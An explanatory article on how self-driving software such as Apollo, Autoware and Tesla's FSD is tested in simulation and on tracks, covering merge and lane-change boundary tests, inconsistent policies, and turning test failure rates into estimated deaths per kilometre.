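In 71% of runs, the car waited at the crosswalk for several seconds after the pedestrian had gone. The share is 93% when judged by waiting time alone. The lower figure probably also depends on how far the pedestrian was from the car's path. The car braked normally on the approach in two thirds of runs, so most of the excess caution came after the danger had passed. The pause can be useful if a second child follows the first, but otherwise it only delays the car.

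The last row is the most relevant to sudden entry. Autoware, which lingered at crosswalks, hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs without a crosswalk and drove aggressively in the rest of those runs. This suggests that the crosswalk, not the pedestrian, made it careful. The crosswalk test alone would have made Autoware look timid and safe around pedestrians.

The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3, running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software, on a test track. In five cases a vehicle turned left across its path, and in another five a child dummy crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The car passed all ten. That is encouraging, but a car that hit the dummy in three out of ten such cases would still pass all five about one time in six. The car also drove at only 32 km/h on that road, and the researchers built the cases around that speed, so the result doesn't show how it would respond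 at 50 km/h. The software is also old, since the 2025 paper already reported these runs.

### Testing at the boundary between going and waiting

A car joining a main road has to choose between going ahead of an approaching vehicle and waiting for it. If the vehicle is very close or very far away, the choice is easy. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, concentrate on the cases in between. They tested Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of two simulators, CARLA and LGSVL, as follows:

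1. They work out how much road the autopilot needs to stop from each speed, and how quickly it accelerates.
2. From this they calculate the smallest gaps at which going is still safe.
3. They run tests with gaps of up to 320 metres, at first 40 metres apart.
4. Wherever the autopilot switches from waiting to going, they add tests at smaller intervals.

When Apollo started from a standstill, it waited if the approaching vehicle was 85 metres away or less and merged safely if the vehicle was 95 metres away or more. At 90 metres, with enough clear road ahead, Apollo pulled out too late and drove into the side of the other vehicle. All eight of its collisions while merging happened at that distance, so testing only at 80 and 120 metres would have missed them.

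3,962 of the 14,506 tests revealed a defect, such as a collision, a software failure or a car that stopped in the middle of a junction. That share doesn't apply to ordinary driving, because the method is designed to find situations that cause defects.

The same tests also measure over-caution. When Autoware approached the main road at 18 km/h, it could have merged safely with the other vehicle 81 metres away, but it merged only when that vehicle was at least 145 metres away. At 80 km/h, the extra 64 metres are almost three seconds of unnecessary waiting. For sudden entry, a tester could similarly focus on exposures that leave the car barely enough room to stop.

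### When staying in the lane is a failure

The researchers also put each autopilot behind a vehicle that blocked its lane, with another lane alongside. A car travelling at speed v can safely change lanes if

- gap behind ≥ u·(x/v) + B(u)
- gap ahead ≥ B(v)

Both gaps are in the other lane. The speed of the vehicle approaching in that lane is u, the distance the car travels while changing lanes is x, and the distance needed to stop from a given speed is B. The rule for the gap behind gives the approaching vehicle room to brake after the lane change.

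For Autoware at 54 km/h, the change covers 13.5 metres and takes 0.9 seconds. A vehicle approaching at 80 km/h travels 20 metres in that time and needs another 60 metres to stop. Autoware therefore needs 80 metres behind it and 30 metres ahead.

The CARLA autopilot had no lane-change collisions at 54 or 72 km/h because it never changed lanes at those speeds, even with gaps of 320 metres. All 209 of its lane-change collisions happened at 18 and 36 km/h, the speeds at which it attempted lane changes.

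Autoware stayed in its lane in all 381 tests, at every speed. Li and colleagues traced this to its planning rules. While moving, it planned such a gradual lane change that it would have hit the vehicle ahead of it, even from 54 metres away. It could turn more sharply if it slowed to a stop, but then it required the approaching vehicle to be 313 metres back.

The 2024 study recorded no defects for Autoware in these tests because nothing went wrong. In their follow-up, Li and colleagues counted the same behaviour, never changing lanes, as a failure. They also tested four neural-network autopilots, and at least two, MILE and Transfuser, never changed lanes either.

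The later classification is more useful. The cars in these tests always had room to stop, so staying in their lane only held up traffic. But when a car has no room to stop, as in the earlier lorry example, staying in its lane can injure someone it would have avoided by swerving into an empty one.

A lane-confined test can't detect a policy that ignores the next lane, because the wall that closes that lane also makes staying the right answer. The tester needs to run the scenario again with the lane open. A policy that brakes well in the first run and swerves in the second is taking the next lane into account, but one that brakes identically in both may not be.

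### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Testers like hard cases because a car that handles them should handle easier ones too. Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if it does, and found that five of the eight they tested were not. LatentDriver had a similar fault in *OnCue*, where it hit more cyclists when it had more time to react.

Apollo behaved oddly when it approached a merge at 54 km/h. In most tests it went first if the other vehicle was 65 to 80 metres away, but it waited if that vehicle was 90 to 150 metres away. This happened because the other vehicle stopped and let Apollo in when it was close, but had time to move aside within its lane and drive past when it was farther away. Passing the tests at the short distances therefore depended on the other vehicle giving way.

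Changes that shouldn't matter can also alter the result. An autopilot called LMDrive merged safely ahead of a vehicle 35 metres away. When the researchers added a second vehicle behind the first, LMDrive waited for both. Some autopilots passed a test but failed it when the researchers rotated the whole scene on the map, keeping every distance and speed the same.

These results don't prove that anyone tuned the software to a test, but they suggest checking by repeating a passed test with small, irrelevant changes. A policy that has learned to watch for children behind parked vehicles should still pass if the vehicles are a different colour.

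### Comparing two policies

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines one scenario as harder than another if passing it implies passing the other. Pass rates from tests of different difficulty can't be compared, and difficulty is easy to overlook.

In the lorry example, with the next lane empty, a policy that can change lanes can pass the test easily, while one that always stays in its lane crashes even if it responds perfectly. That result doesn't show which policy chooses its speed better or brakes sooner. To find that out, the tester has to close the next lane for both cars and use a distance from which both can stop.

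Failure rates may not be comparable even when the test is designed to be fair. In the 2024 study, each autopilot starts at the distance it needs to stop. From 54 km/h, that is 32 metres for Apollo and 16 for the CARLA autopilot, so the two face different tests. This is reasonable for judging their decisions, since neither has to stop faster than its brakes allow. But someone deciding which car to allow on a street would want both tested at the same distance from the pedestrian.

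The researchers also ran more lane-change tests on Apollo (2,688) than on Autoware (381), because they added tests wherever an autopilot's response changed, and Autoware's never did. An erratic autopilot therefore gets more tests in the range where it is likely to fail.

A policy can also do badly in a comparison with others simply because other vehicles hit it more often. Li and colleagues report that in one set of tests based on CARLA's public ranking, 25 of 104 collisions weren't the tested car's fault.

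### From failed tests to deaths per kilometre

A failure rate in tests says nothing about deaths until someone multiplies it by how often the situation arises and how deadly the collisions are:

deaths per km = (events per km) × (share that end in a collision) × (risk of death in a collision)

The tester works this out for each situation and adds up the results. In the following example, the risks of death come from the worked example with the running child, and all the other figures are invented:

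| | Street, 50 km/h | Highway, 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Child runs out on a collision course, per billion km | 1,000 times | Once |
| Risk of death if the car hits the child | 1% | 93% |
| Policy A collides in | 10% of tests | 60% of tests |
| Policy B collides in | 30% of tests | 20% of tests |

Policy B fails fewer tests than policy A but kills about twice as many children on the road. With equal numbers of street and highway tests, A fails 35% overall and B fails 25%. On the road, A causes 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 1 death per billion kilometres on streets and 1 × 0.60 × 0.93 = 0.56 on highways, about 1.6 in all. B causes 3 on streets and 0.19 on highways, about 3.2 in all.

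If children ran onto highways ten times as often as the table assumes, A would cause 6.6 deaths and B would cause 4.9, so B would be safer. The test results are the same in both cases. Only the assumed frequency differs, and nobody has a good estimate of how often children run onto highways.

The frequency also has to count only events like the one tested. Euro NCAP's dummy is always on a collision course, but most children who run into a street do so when no car is on course to hit them, so those events don't belong in the first row of the table.

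Repeated tests also inflate the count of faults. A test-generating program called DoppelTest produced 52 collisions in 330 scenarios, but Li and colleagues report that only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in vehicles that didn't affect what the car should do.

The Driving Intelligence Test builds the weighting into the simulation through importance sampling. Suppose another driver does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 encounters. The simulator can make this happen in one of every ten and count each resulting collision as a thousandth of a collision. If 10,000 simulated encounters produce 50 such collisions, the estimated rate is 0.05 collisions per 10,000 encounters, or five per million.

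Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town in this way. The route stayed the same, but traffic varied at random from lap to lap, which makes it harder to tune software to the test. Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashed once every 332 miles, about a thousand times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. To check the simulation, they measured the crash rate of its human-like drivers, which was within 3% of the real rate.

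The laps also revealed faults nobody had thought to test for. At one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck when another vehicle edged in at a particular angle. Elsewhere, it stopped at a green light for a vehicle facing a red light. Liu and colleagues cite research in which more than 90% of self-driving-car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so faults in ordinary traffic may matter more than rare emergencies.

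The estimate counts crashes of any severity, and the examples are all collisions between vehicles. A similar estimate for hidden children would require a realistic model of when and where children run into the road. Comparing the crash rate of simulated human drivers with the real rate could serve as a check on that model too, but pedestrian deaths are so rare that measuring the real rate would take far more real-world driving.
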